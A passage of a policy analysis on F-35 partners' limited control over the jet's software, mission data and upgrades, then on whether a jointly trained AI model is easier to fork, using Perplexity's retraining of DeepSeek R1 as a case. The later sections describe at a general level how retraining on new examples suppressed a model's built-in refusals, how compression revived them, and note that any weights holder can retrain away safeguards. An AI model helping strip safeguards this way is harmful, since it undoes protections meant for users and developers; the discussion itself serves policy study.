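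The American case for withholding the source code rested partly on secrecy. StrategyPage's *F-35 Tries To Keep Its Secrets* (2009) describes the risk that a hostile or competing state might obtain the code. A reader of the code might learn how the aircraft recognizes a radar and which signals it would miss, and every additional copy would have given spies another target. The partners were also potential competitors. Britain and Italy are now developing a fighter with Japan, and Lockheed Martin presumably did not want them to start from the F-35's code.

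The United States also wanted to keep one common configuration. Schreiber said a central facility would integrate software changes and distribute new flight programs to everyone, according to GCAC News' *US won't share F-35 code* (2009). If all nine states had kept their own versions, engineers would have had to merge each common update into nine programs and test each one, because a mistake in the code could cause a crash or make a weapon fail. Bronk attributes part of the program's long delays to exhaustive American testing, so nine versions might have delayed the aircraft even more.

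These arguments are strong against letting every partner fly its own software, but weaker against letting a trusted ally inspect parts of the code or prepare changes for the United States to test. Some access of this kind did exist. For *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (2011), Moore, Ito and colleagues interviewed 16 British officials and industry representatives. One said their company was getting the code it needed. Another said their company had never been given access to the software and worried that it would not fully understand the aircraft when something failed. With so few interviews, nearly all anonymous, it is hard to tell which experience was more typical.

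The interviewees also disagreed about how much the refusal mattered. James Arbuthnot, chairman of the Defence Committee, thought Britain would be at America's mercy if it needed approval to upgrade the aircraft, but he did not consider this urgent. One official thought even written assurances might not be enough and wanted an exit strategy. Britain considered operational sovereignty in its 2010 defense review and stayed in the program.

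Britain was in a weaker position in 2009 than in 2006 because it had signed the production agreement, its companies had F-35 work, and it had no other aircraft ready for its carriers. Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, says that Britain also asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and that the United States refused in 2009 because it judged that the partners were committed. He offers no document as evidence of this motive.

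### Reprogramming laboratories and mission data

The partners did get ways to influence the mission data files, which the aircraft's software needs to recognize a radar's signal and respond properly. According to Bronk, Russia operates more than 40 types of military radar, and their signals regularly change from one week or month to the next.

Suppose a Russian air defense radar starts sending pulses in a new pattern. An intelligence aircraft or another sensor first has to record the signal. Analysts then have to notice it among terabytes of other recordings, work out which radar sent it and from where, and make sure it is not a decoy. Specialists translate the result into a new mission data file. Once the crew has loaded the file, the F-35 can warn the pilot about that radar and, ideally, jam it.

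Britain and Australia share a laboratory in the United States, called ACURL, where they can create their own mission data with considerably more freedom than other partners have. The laboratory's name also includes Canada, which its founders expected to join. Italy and Norway share another laboratory with less access, and Bronk believes the Netherlands may join it.

A US Air Force unit, the Partner Support Complex, also programs and tests mission data for eleven countries, including Britain and Australia. These countries pay for all of this work, but American policy forbids them to test the data independently outside the continental United States. They therefore have some influence over what goes into the data, while the United States controls where anyone can test it.

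A small air force would gain little from its own laboratory. Bronk cites the Czech Republic and Switzerland, which could not collect signals quickly enough to keep the files current. They are better off with American data, since the United States has the best collection system. Even Britain's control over mission data depends on intelligence aircraft and skilled analysts as much as on permission to edit a file. Access to the source code would not remove this practical limit on operational sovereignty.

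### Updates, logistics software and spare parts

All F-35 operators need a steady supply of parts, and most also rely on a computer network, ALIS, to keep their aircraft ready. ALIS tracks maintenance and orders parts, and crews use it to load mission data and retrieve data recorded in flight. A successor, ODIN, is gradually replacing it. TWZ reports that several countries have built firewalls to protect some of their national data. Israel has an agreement that lets it operate outside the network, though it still needs parts from abroad.

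Many of the aircraft's electronic components come in sealed boxes that the operator has to send to designated facilities for repair, partly because of American export controls. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney also hold data rights that limit who may do other maintenance. Spare parts are often scarce even for the US armed forces, so an operator that lost access to the supply chain would soon have to take parts from some aircraft to keep others flying.

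This dependence also causes problems in ordinary times. Antrobus told the Lords that in 2024 Lockheed Martin delivered every F-35 late, by an average of 238 days. According to Bronk, a major package of upgrades is five to six years behind schedule. Britain can't speed up the common software by putting its own engineers on it, and Antrobus thinks Britain has no more power to enforce the timetable than the US government, which has struggled to do so. But Bronk points out that Norway, the Netherlands and Australia have got more out of their fleets despite the same delays. He blames many of Britain's problems on buying too few aircraft too slowly and employing too few engineers.

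Export controls can slow even simple changes. Interviewees told Moore and Ito's team that Washington usually took six to nine months to process an F-35-related request. When a supplier's factory burned, one British company decided to wait for the supplier to rebuild, because getting American approval for another one would have been harder.

### Turkey's removal in 2019

Turkey contributed $175 million to the F-35's development, and Turkish companies were major suppliers. In 2019, the United States, with support from other partners, removed Turkey from the program, mainly because it had bought the S-400, a Russian air defense system. The American concern was presumably similar to the one behind the refusal to share source code, since operating the S-400 alongside the F-35 might have exposed some of the jet's secrets.

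Turkey wanted the F-35 and had already paid for some of the aircraft, but the United States stopped their delivery, along with parts and other equipment. The program then moved the Turkish companies' work elsewhere. Under the Eurofighter agreement, a state that left had to compensate the others for some of the trouble it caused. Turkey lost aircraft and work it had been counting on, even though it had not chosen to leave.

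Turkey's removal weakens the argument that a partner is safe because its companies make important parts. Antrobus told the Lords that the program is so interwoven that it would not work properly if any partner left. But it continued without Turkey, though replacing the Turkish suppliers surely took money and time. Removing Britain would be considerably harder because it makes a much larger share of the aircraft.

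Turkey's removal is weaker evidence of what would happen to a fleet already in service, because the United States only had to prevent deliveries. It did not have to disable aircraft Turkey was already flying or decide whether to cut off an ally during a war. Turkey has since negotiated about returning to the program while developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024.

### The "kill switch" debate

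In March 2025, the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence support for Ukraine. European newspapers then asked whether the United States could disable other countries' F-35s remotely. General Frederik Vansina, the Belgian chief of defense, said there was no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defense department said nobody could block the aircraft from outside and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defense. On March 18, the Joint Program Office said, "There is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*.

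British ministers were less direct. When asked about a kill switch, Coaker (2026) repeated in *F-35 Aircraft* that Britain had the operational sovereignty to use its aircraft when and where it chose. The UK Defence Journal reported this as a rejection of the kill-switch claim. Coaker certainly meant to reassure, but he described what Britain is entitled to do and did not say whether anyone could technically prevent it.

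There are good reasons to doubt that a hidden switch exists. Bronk found no evidence of one and argued that it would endanger American aircraft, because an enemy that discovered it could use it against them. The policy of distributing common software strengthens his argument, since a switch in the partners' aircraft would be hard to keep out of American ones. This isn't proof, and a partner that can't read the source code has limited ways to check for itself.

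A government could put a fleet out of action without a kill switch by stopping parts deliveries, closing access to the logistics network or withholding new mission data. TWZ expects that the aircraft would soon become unusable and that those still flying would be much less capable. Bronk calls this a "soft kill switch" and agrees that it could make a fleet very difficult to operate in the medium term. Unlike a remote command, this would leave the operator some time to use the aircraft it had ready.

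Bronk nevertheless thinks this is the wrong thing for Britain to worry about. An American government determined to stop British forces from fighting could also withhold satellite support, electronic warfare help and munitions. He doubts Britain could prepare for that within a decade, and would rather it spent money on tasks it currently expects American forces to do, such as destroying Russian air defenses. His argument is convincing for a major war, but less reassuring for a smaller political dispute in which the United States might delay an update or a shipment of parts to put pressure on an ally. A British parliamentary committee warned in March 2026 that President Donald Trump might use such leverage, and it listed the F-35 among the areas of dependence, according to Sky News' *UK and NATO allies need to prepare to defend Europe without US* (2026).

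Few buyers have changed their plans because of these fears. In March 2025, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, began reviewing his country's order for 88 aircraft, and Portugal's defense minister also expressed doubts about buying the F-35. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* notes that neither man mentioned a kill switch. Carney referred to the "geopolitical environment", which suggests a broader loss of trust. Spain, which has decided against the F-35B, also had industrial reasons to prefer a European aircraft. In October 2025, Britain still intended to buy another 27 F-35s. Bronk told the Lords that no other aircraft in European service came close to the F-35. He also said that Trump's return to office had made it politically much harder to argue against building Britain's next fighter with Italy and Japan.

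## The right to add national systems: Israel's F-35I

Israel was the first country outside the founding partnership to order the F-35, and it was allowed to alter the aircraft more than most of the states that had paid to develop it. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Lockheed Martin F-35 “Adir”*, Israel agreed in 2003 to pay "millions" for a limited part in the program. Britain, by comparison, had committed $2 billion. Israel's version, the F-35I Adir, carries Israeli command and communications software and some Israeli electronic warfare equipment to detect and jam enemy radars.

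### What Israel asked for

Israel usually alters the American fighters it buys. With American permission, it put its own electronics and weapons into its F-15s and F-16s. It also had access to their software and later exported some of the improvements. It wanted to do the same with the F-35. In September 2008 it requested 25 aircraft, with an option on 50 more, for up to $15.2 billion. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Israel* (2008), the official notice to Congress, lists electronic warfare and command systems, external fuel tanks, a reprogramming center and "unique systems or sovereign requirements". It also lists the American logistics network and 15 years of visits by American officials and contractors. The notice does not show that the United States agreed to everything Israel requested.

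According to Defense Industry Daily's *Adir Who?*, a chronology compiled largely from press reports, Israel had three main demands by September 2009: its own electronic warfare systems, its own communications, and the ability to maintain the aircraft independently. It also wanted to fit the Python 5 air-to-air missile and the Spice guided bomb. Electronic warfare was probably the hardest demand to give up, because Israel wanted to react to new radar signals immediately and without telling anyone else what it knew about enemy signals.

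In February 2009, a journalist asked Major General Charles Davis, who ran the F-35 program, whether foreign customers could install their own systems or customize the software. He answered "No", and added that customization was "not doable by Israelis sticking boxes in the airplane". In November, Jon Schreiber, the official who refused source code to every partner, said Israel's F-35s could have Israeli command systems, Python missiles and Spice bombs. His office still opposed an Israeli electronic warfare suite.

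Israel signed for about 20 aircraft in October 2010 without settling that question. In July 2012, Reuters reported a $450 million agreement to include Israeli electronic warfare systems after all. Washington Free Beacon's *Pentagon* gives the figure as $400 million and describes the agreement as the last hurdle in the sale.

### What Israel obtained

The evidence is good for some of these systems and poor for others:

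| Israeli demand | What Israel has | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Command and communications software | An Israeli system linked to the aircraft's electronics | The manufacturer confirms it |
| Electronic warfare | Some Israeli equipment | Pentagon contracts cover the work; how much Israel replaced is a press claim |
| Israeli weapons | Work to certify them | A Pentagon contract covers certification; that Spice is already integrated is a press claim |
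| External fuel tanks | A contract signed in 2026 | The Israeli defense ministry confirms it |
| Test aircraft | One, in Israel since November 2020 | The Israeli Air Force announced it |
| Maintenance at home | Some work at Israeli bases | Pentagon contracts show support work there; full independence was only an aim in 2016 |
| Source code of the main software | Nothing known | American officials refused it, and no later source shows a change |

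Press accounts of the electronic warfare equipment do not quite agree. *Israel Will Bolt Drop Tanks Onto the F-35*, a post on MiGFlug's company blog, reports that Israel has replaced parts of the original suite. Osborn, a former Pentagon acquisition expert, describes the standard suite working alongside Israeli jamming pods. Both could be right, but neither account is official, and people who know the details have good reason not to disclose them. The contracts are more reliable but less specific. Janes reports that a $148 million contract from 2018 covered "Israel-unique weapons certification", modification kits and electronic warfare analysis, without naming the weapons.

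Israel almost certainly does not have the source code of the F-35's main software. Schreiber's refusal in 2009 applied to everyone, and in 2010 Aviation Week reported that Israel would not get the code it needed to alter the aircraft's threat and jamming libraries, and that the United States would make those changes when a new threat appeared. The 2012 agreement may have given Israel more control over electronic warfare, but Israel still pays Lockheed Martin to change the aircraft's software, which it would probably not need to do if it could rewrite the software itself. Under a contract described in Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel’s F-35I Adir*, the company will write three software packages by March 2030 so that Israeli systems can work with the aircraft.

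### Applications beside the main software

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Israeli command and communications system. It uses software-defined radios, which can transmit differently after a software update, without new hardware. Aviation Week's *Israel’s F-35 App And Its Implications* describes the system as an upgrade of one Israel already flew on its F-15s and F-16s, and compares it to a phone app. Israel can write and change its own application while Lockheed Martin keeps control of the main software, much as a phone company keeps control of the operating system but lets other developers write programs that use certain functions.

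Suppose an Israeli ground station finds a missile launcher and sends its position to an F-35. An Israeli radio on the aircraft receives the message, and an Israeli application decrypts it and passes the position to the main computer, which shows it to the pilot. The application and the computer exchange data in an agreed format, or interface. Israel can change its encryption the next day without asking Lockheed Martin to alter anything, and Lockheed Martin can update the main software without merging Israeli code into it, as long as the interface stays the same. The real interface is secret, so the details may differ, but this independence is the arrangement's basic advantage, and it avoids much of the expense of separate national versions.

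An application can do only what the interface allows, so if Israel wants information that the main computer does not pass on, Lockheed Martin has to change the main software. Adding a missile takes far more work than adding a message to a display, because the main software also has to handle the missile's targeting and release. Electronic warfare equipment has to react almost instantly without interfering with the aircraft's own radar. These requirements may be one reason the United States accepted Israeli communications systems earlier than Israeli jamming systems.

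The customization was expensive, at about $614 million across the contracts below, or about $8 million for each of the 75 aircraft Israel plans to have. There may be other contracts. Two development contracts from 2012 and 2014 came to $428 million, close to the reported price of the electronic warfare agreement. The rest of the total is the 2018 contract, two contracts worth $26.8 million that JNS (2025) reports, and $11.4 million for the three software packages.

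Israel still depends on the United States for parts, for changes to the main software and for permission to modify the aircraft. In December 2022, it grounded eleven of its F-35s on the advice of the American program office after an F-35B crashed in Texas. The systems Israel had added could not protect it from a possible fault in the common design. External fuel tanks were on Israel's list in 2008, but the defense ministry did not announce the contract for them until May 2026. Israel may have given the tanks a low priority for some of that time, so the United States was not necessarily responsible for the whole delay.

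### Why Israel got more than paying partners

The American position softened between February and November 2009, and the timing of Israel's order may help explain why. The F-35 was late, its price was rising, and partners were delaying orders. In October, a plan for eight countries to buy 368 aircraft together collapsed. The Israeli newspaper Ha'aretz attributed the new American flexibility to recent meetings with Lockheed Martin and to fears of low orders. The program's need for customers had become more urgent over those nine months, while Israel's military reputation, industry and political support had changed little.

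The change was probably smaller than Davis's "No" suggests. In March, the Israeli defense ministry was already saying that the aircraft would carry Israeli systems, apparently meaning radios and data links. Davis may have been ruling out new hardware and deeper changes while his colleagues negotiated over communications.

Israel's earlier combat record helped indirectly, by making its order a valuable endorsement of an aircraft that other countries were hesitating to buy. Israel was also the first country to use the F-35 in combat, but it announced this in May 2018, six years after the electronic warfare agreement.

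Israel's role as a parts supplier explains less of its success in winning concessions. IAI signed its contract to make F-35 wings, worth up to $2.5 billion, in April 2013, after Israel had obtained its main concessions, so the work looks more like another benefit of the deal than a source of pressure. British companies are also major suppliers, yet Britain is still waiting for its missiles to be integrated. A more important advantage was that Israeli companies had working electronics they could adapt, since a state with no systems of its own gains little from the right to add them.

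American military aid paid for Israel's first 50 F-35s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Israel still had some bargaining power because it could have spent the aid on another American fighter. Boeing was offering the F-15SE, a stealthier F-15 that Israel could fully customize, for around $100 million, with delivery as early as 2011. The F-15SE was less stealthy than the F-35 and did not fly until July 2010, but it was a more credible alternative than Britain had, since the British needed an aircraft that could operate from carriers without catapults. Choosing the F-15SE would have hurt Lockheed Martin without damaging Israel's relations with Washington.

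Aid also made customization easier to afford. In late 2009, Janes reported that Israel would leave its own equipment out of the first aircraft to limit their price, which was already above $130 million each. Israel could spend some of its aid at Israeli companies, a benefit that the Council on Foreign Relations says no other recipient gets. The current aid agreement, which runs to 2028, phases out this benefit (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so Israel will probably have to pay for more of its own equipment.

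The United States also had a political reason to let Israel alter the aircraft. It has traditionally kept Israel's weapons ahead of those it sells to Arab states, either by selling the Arab states a less capable version or by letting Israel improve its own. The F-35 talks also covered possible exports to Arab countries. Israeli equipment could preserve some of Israel's advantage if Washington later made those sales, an argument no European partner could offer.

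One case cannot show how much each factor contributed. Political support and aid probably made an exception for Israel possible, and the shortage of orders explains why the United States began to make one in 2009. Timing may still have mattered for the electronic warfare agreement, which came after Israel had signed for its first aircraft. Israel had an option on 55 more, and Lockheed Martin still needed the orders.

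### Britain's wait for Meteor and Spear 3

Britain also has negotiated rights. The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) reports that Britain's early investment gave it 25 percent of the votes on development and design decisions. A bilateral annex to the 2006 memorandum of understanding sets out Britain's requirements for operational sovereignty. Britain already uses a short-range missile, ASRAAM, on its F-35s. But it wanted two more missiles by December 2024 and now expects to have both in full service only in the early 2030s.

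| | Spear 3 | Meteor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attack ground targets from a safe distance | Attack aircraft beyond visual range |
| First flight on an F-35B | Early 2026 | February 2025 |
| Main causes of delay | Supplier's poor performance; a British contract that did not prioritize delivery; a late American component | Low priority in the global program; too few opportunities for integration |
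| Current substitute | Paveway IV bomb, which lacks the range | American AIM-120D missile |

Britain and its supplier bear much of the blame for the delay to Spear 3. DVIDS's *F‑35B achieves first flight with the UK’s precision long-range strike missile* reports that in May the missile still needed jettison trials and tests with the aircraft's mission systems. Meteor is better evidence of the problem with a shared program, because the missile was ready. British Typhoons have carried it on alert since December 2018. Britain awarded a £41 million contract to integrate it on the F-35 in 2017, according to Shephard Media's *MBDA’s Meteor completes first F-35B test flight*. An F-35B first carried a Meteor in flight in February 2025 and later released one with an inert warhead from its weapons bay, without starting the missile's motor (Soha's *Thử nghiệm lịch sử*).

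Both missiles depend on American laboratories and test aircraft, and on Block 4, a package of upgrades for the whole F-35 fleet. In 2013 Britain expected Block 4 by 2022, but the program office now expects to complete it by 2033. The aircraft also need new computers. Airforce Technology's *Snapshot* reports that only 13 of Britain's 47 F-35Bs had them in June 2026. The rest would have to wait for new hardware even if the missiles were already integrated.

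A minister said in 2026 that Britain would not continue with Meteor's mid-life upgrade and would invest in its successor, according to OKDIARIO's *Goodbye to the Meteor upgrade*. Britain may therefore already be preparing to replace Meteor by the time the missile reaches the F-35.

Britain pays 4.6 percent of the program's shared costs and the United States almost 82 percent, so American needs will usually come first. The National Audit Office notes that partners can request changes through an established process, but that influence also matters a great deal. British officials fear that Britain is losing influence by being slow to order its planned aircraft. Airforce Technology's *UK claims “expanding” F-35 fleet but no new fighters until 2030s* reports that Britain has no aircraft in the next five production lots, 18 to 22. The promise of future orders helped Israel, but it is less persuasive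 from a buyer that keeps postponing them.

The comparison still somewhat exaggerates Israel's advantage. Israel's clearest success was a communications application, while Britain is trying to integrate missiles, which is much harder. The published contracts do not show how long Israel's own weapons took to integrate or whether all of them are ready.

### Rights for one buyer and for many

Israel's agreement made the F-35 valuable enough that Israel did not buy another fighter instead. Israel obtained its rights in stages, and most new equipment required another contract and American approval. This was slower than owning the code, but Israel did not have to pay to develop its own aircraft, and the United States kept a customer.

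Such rights would be easiest to extend to many partners for software that works through a common interface. Each state could pay for its own application, and the program would mainly have to check that it was secure and did not disturb the main software. Weapons are harder to add because they all need the same engineers, laboratories and test aircraft. If eight partners each wanted to add two weapons, and the program could integrate two a year, the last partner would wait eight years even without technical problems. More test aircraft would help, and partners can share the work. For the Meteor missile, Britain leads integration on the F-35B and Italy is paying for integration on the F-35A.

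A partner that needs its own weapons by a certain date would therefore have to negotiate reserved laboratory time, access to test aircraft and a deadline for the lead nation to make any necessary changes to the main software, as well as permission to add the weapons. The United States might refuse these terms because meeting them could delay its own upgrades. But the partner would learn of a refusal before it ordered the aircraft, while it could still buy something else.

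## Whether a jointly trained AI model is easier to fork than an aircraft

Forking a joint product means taking a copy and developing it separately. When a partner leaves a project, an AI model is far easier to fork than an aircraft. An F-35 partner cannot add its own missile without American help, whereas a state that holds a copy of a model's weights can retrain the model on its own computers without asking anyone, and can keep using it after leaving the project. But the copy goes out of date much faster than an aircraft does, and the partners may have set up the project so that nobody can copy the weights.

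### What a departing partner needs

To build a joint aircraft alone, a state needs the drawings, the test results and the reasons behind the design. It also needs engineers who understand them, as well as factories, tools and suppliers. Germany received the complete development results of MEADS, along with prototypes, but never turned them into a finished weapon. France found it easier to leave the European fighter program because Dassault already had a demonstrator and the people who had designed it.

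An AI developer starts with a huge collection of text and other data. The training code feeds this data to the model in pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or rewards answers that score well, until it behaves roughly as described in the behavior specification. The result is a large file of weights. To use the model, an operator loads this file onto specialized chips, which calculate the answer one token at a time. The operator does not need the training data or code.

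A copy of the weights therefore contains the result of the training but not the means to repeat it. For example, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of its R1 model but did not publish the training data with its paper on the model. A state with only the weights cannot search the data for the cause of a strange behavior, or correct the data and retrain the model.

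A partner that holds a model's weights still has more freedom than an F-35 partner that has the aircraft's software but not its source code. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, but the holder can change the model's behavior by training it on new examples. This is less exact than editing code, because the training may also change other behavior unintentionally.

| What the state needs | For an aircraft | For an AI model |
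|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, test results and the reasons for decisions | The weights, to run and alter the model; the data and training code as well, to build another |
| People | Engineers who can integrate a whole aircraft | A small team to retrain the model; a much larger one to train its successor |
| Production | Factories, tools and suppliers | A copied file, and enough chips to run it |
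| Upgrades | New equipment and software over decades | A new model within months, if the state wants to keep up |

### Copying and retraining are cheap

Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a model derived from R1 with 671 billion parameters, or individual weights. Each takes two bytes, so the file is about 1.34 terabytes. A state leaving the program could copy it in about 18 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The other partners would keep their own copies, whereas they would have to do without any prototype or factory tools that the state took. They would still lose the departing state's future payments and their exclusive hold on the model.

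Changing the model also takes far less computing than creating it. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

Suppose a state retrains a model of this size on 40,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. That makes 240 million tokens and takes about 10²¹ calculations. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, about 4,000 times as many, to train an updated version of R1 in May 2025. The 10²¹ figure is probably too high, because R1 uses only some of its weights for each token.

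A bigger change in behavior would need more examples, which somebody has to write and check. Retraining also takes considerable hardware. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining a model of about 700 billion parameters as beyond the resources of academic researchers, but a government that could afford a share of the original training run could presumably afford to retrain the model.

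### How Perplexity altered R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model reasoned well, but it refused to answer questions or repeated official positions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The American company Perplexity then made a version without this behavior, called R1 1776. The two companies were not partners, but Perplexity changed a finished model's behavior without relying on its original developer, which is roughly what a departing state would have to do.

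The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system that recognized questions about them in several languages. The company used this system to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses. It then needed accurate, well-reasoned answers to train the model on. Perplexity called obtaining them one of its biggest challenges and has not disclosed exactly where they came from.

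The company tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and AI judges. It reported that the model no longer avoided the subjects and did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. The company was testing its own product, but other researchers have tested it too.

Naseh and colleagues assembled 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, to isolate behavior peculiar to R1. R1 answered 97 percent of the prompts with a stock statement favorable to China and refused the rest outright. R1 1776 did neither on any of the prompts, so Perplexity had achieved its main aim.

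### Side effects of the change

The new answers were not necessarily better. Naseh and colleagues ran 600 of their prompts through the original R1 and used two OpenAI models to judge whether its answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. One model rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and the other did so in 62.5 percent. With 600 prompts, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. One of the OpenAI models marked both claims as false.

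AI judges make mistakes too, and the test does not show what caused the errors. Some may have been in the training answers, or the model may have learned to give full and critical answers on subjects it knew little about. Mathematics tests could not have revealed these errors in either case, so a state that changes how a model discusses history also has to check the model's historical accuracy.

Another test found that some of the old behavior had survived. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Operators often compress a model by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory it needs. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of topics, most of them politically sensitive in China, but the compressed copy refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer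 confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was running the compressed one in its live service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Naseh and colleagues found no refusals at all, but the two teams tested different versions, so both findings can be right. A state with a fork should therefore test the exact version it will use. It should also test that version on tasks like those it will use it for, because the original R1 refused direct questions about sensitive subjects but translated and summarized articles about them without any sign of censorship.

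The smaller model descends from Llama-3.3-70B, made by the American company Meta. Llama answered the questions about China, but DeepSeek's reasoning version of it refused them. DeepSeek makes such versions by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and Naseh and colleagues found that censorship can spread this way, though imperfectly. A state that trains its fork on answers from someone else's model may therefore import behavior it left the project to avoid.

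Perplexity's retraining of R1 suppressed its refusals, but compressing the model brought them back, so the retraining had probably hidden the effects of the earlier training without removing them. These refusals were narrow and quite easy to recognize. Attitudes that a model absorbs from trillions of tokens in its original training may be harder to find and change, especially for a state that cannot examine the data. A partner that cares about such attitudes would have to influence the choice of data before training starts, much as an air force has to settle an aircraft's weight before design begins.

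### A copy is useless without chips

At 16 bits per weight, a single working copy of a model like R1 needs at least 17 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits, it needs at least 9. Serving a whole government takes many copies, so a state with few chips has a strong reason to compress its fork, but compression brought the refusals back in R1 1776.

Many states have few chips or none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud data centers, 30 of which offer the kind of chips AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent. Demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A departing state might end up renting chips from a company in a country it has just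 fallen out with.

The other partners might control a departing state's supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies, with access to advanced chips as a main incentive to take part. A state that left such a project could lose future chip deliveries as well as future models. Like an F-35 operator, it would depend on others for supplies, but the chips it had already installed would keep working for years.

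Gomes adds that being able to run a model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train, adapt or align one. Perplexity already had engineers who could retrain R1. A state that had left all the technical work to its partners would have the same file but know much less about how to modify it.

### How fast a copy ages

A fighter can stay in service for decades, partly because its rivals also take decades to develop. AI models replace each other much faster. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then has been a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024 and the typical leader led for about seven weeks.

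Suppose the joint model is the best in the world on the day a partner leaves with a copy. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a copy that isn't improved for two years would be 28 points behind, more than the 24-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out more than two years apart.

The copy would also soon lose its advantage over models that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, these "open-weight" models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026 (an earlier estimate was three months and 7 points). The true gap may be larger. The best models gain 14 points a year, so they would need almost seven months to gain 8 points, rather than four. On a test of furniture assembly described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind.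 *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. The copy's advantage would then last four to eight months.

This makes the copy less important. A state that leaves without the weights can download an open model and retrain it, as Perplexity did, and within a year it will probably have something better than the model it left behind. A state that leaves a fighter program can't do this, because nobody publishes a nearly current fighter design for others to build. But companies may stop releasing their weights, so this option may not last. The newsletter Interconnects also argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models stay in "perpetual catch-up", though it expects them to stay close to closed ones in coding.

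An old model can still be useful. A ministry that translates documents may not care who leads the index, and an older model gets cheaper to run as chips and software improve. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. An old model is less useful for cyber defense, because a state's opponents will be using newer ones.

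### What a fork costs on the first day and after two years

An example shows how different the first day is from the following two years. Four states have paid €1 billion for a training run, or €250 million each. One of them leaves with a copy of the weights and makes the following assumptions, none of which comes from a real project:

- It buys 1,000 chips at €40,000 each, including the building and network, for €40 million.
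- Running them costs €8 million a year.
- Each time it changes a model's behavior, it spends €5 million on examples and training and €5 million on testing.
- A new training run still costs €1 billion, and a state needs one every year to keep up.

The fork costs €50 million on the first day, 5 percent of the price of the original training run. Copying the model file costs practically nothing. The state then has to decide how up to date to keep its model.

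| What the state does | Total after two years (€ million) | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the copy as it is | 66 | 28 points behind the best model |
| Switches to the newest open model every six months | 96 | 15 points behind, just before its next switch |
| Trains a new model alone each year | 2,086 | Near the best model, if all goes well |
| Stays, with the same chips, and shares two new runs | 556 | Near the best model, if the project keeps up |

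The 15 points are the sum of the 8 points by which open models trail and the 7 points that the best models gain in six months. Staying in the joint project saves the state about €1.5 billion compared with training alone, but the state has to accept the project's behavior specification. Switching between open models costs much less than staying or training alone, and the state can still choose how its model behaves. This option does not use the copied weights after the first six months.

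The result depends heavily on the number of chips. With 20,000 instead of 1,000, the first day would cost €810 million, nearly as much as the training run. Belfield also expects training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars if current trends continue, which would make it even less realistic for a partner to leave and train alone.

Money does not guarantee that a state can build a leading model either. China has many more chips and engineers than most states that would join such a project, yet Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

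### Who holds the weights

All of this assumes that a partner can get the weights. Belfield's joint project would train its models at facilities with extensive security controls. He cites a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND and notes that no AI company met even the third in 2024, so none was likely to stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. A project that spent heavily on better security would be unlikely to let each partner take the weights home without discussion.

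The most restrictive arrangement is remote access, in which the weights stay in one data center and the partners send their questions over a network. A state that leaves takes nothing with it, and it can lose access within minutes, much faster than a supply cutoff would ground an F-35. The operator controls any filters around the model. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 prompts when they ran it themselves, but was much stricter on its official website. A state with remote access might not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter the operator had recently added.

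Giving each state a copy solves this problem but makes theft more likely. If each site has a 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of four sites loses them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the partners would have to trust each other's intentions as well as each other's security. They could require a departing state to delete its copy, but they could not verify that it had.

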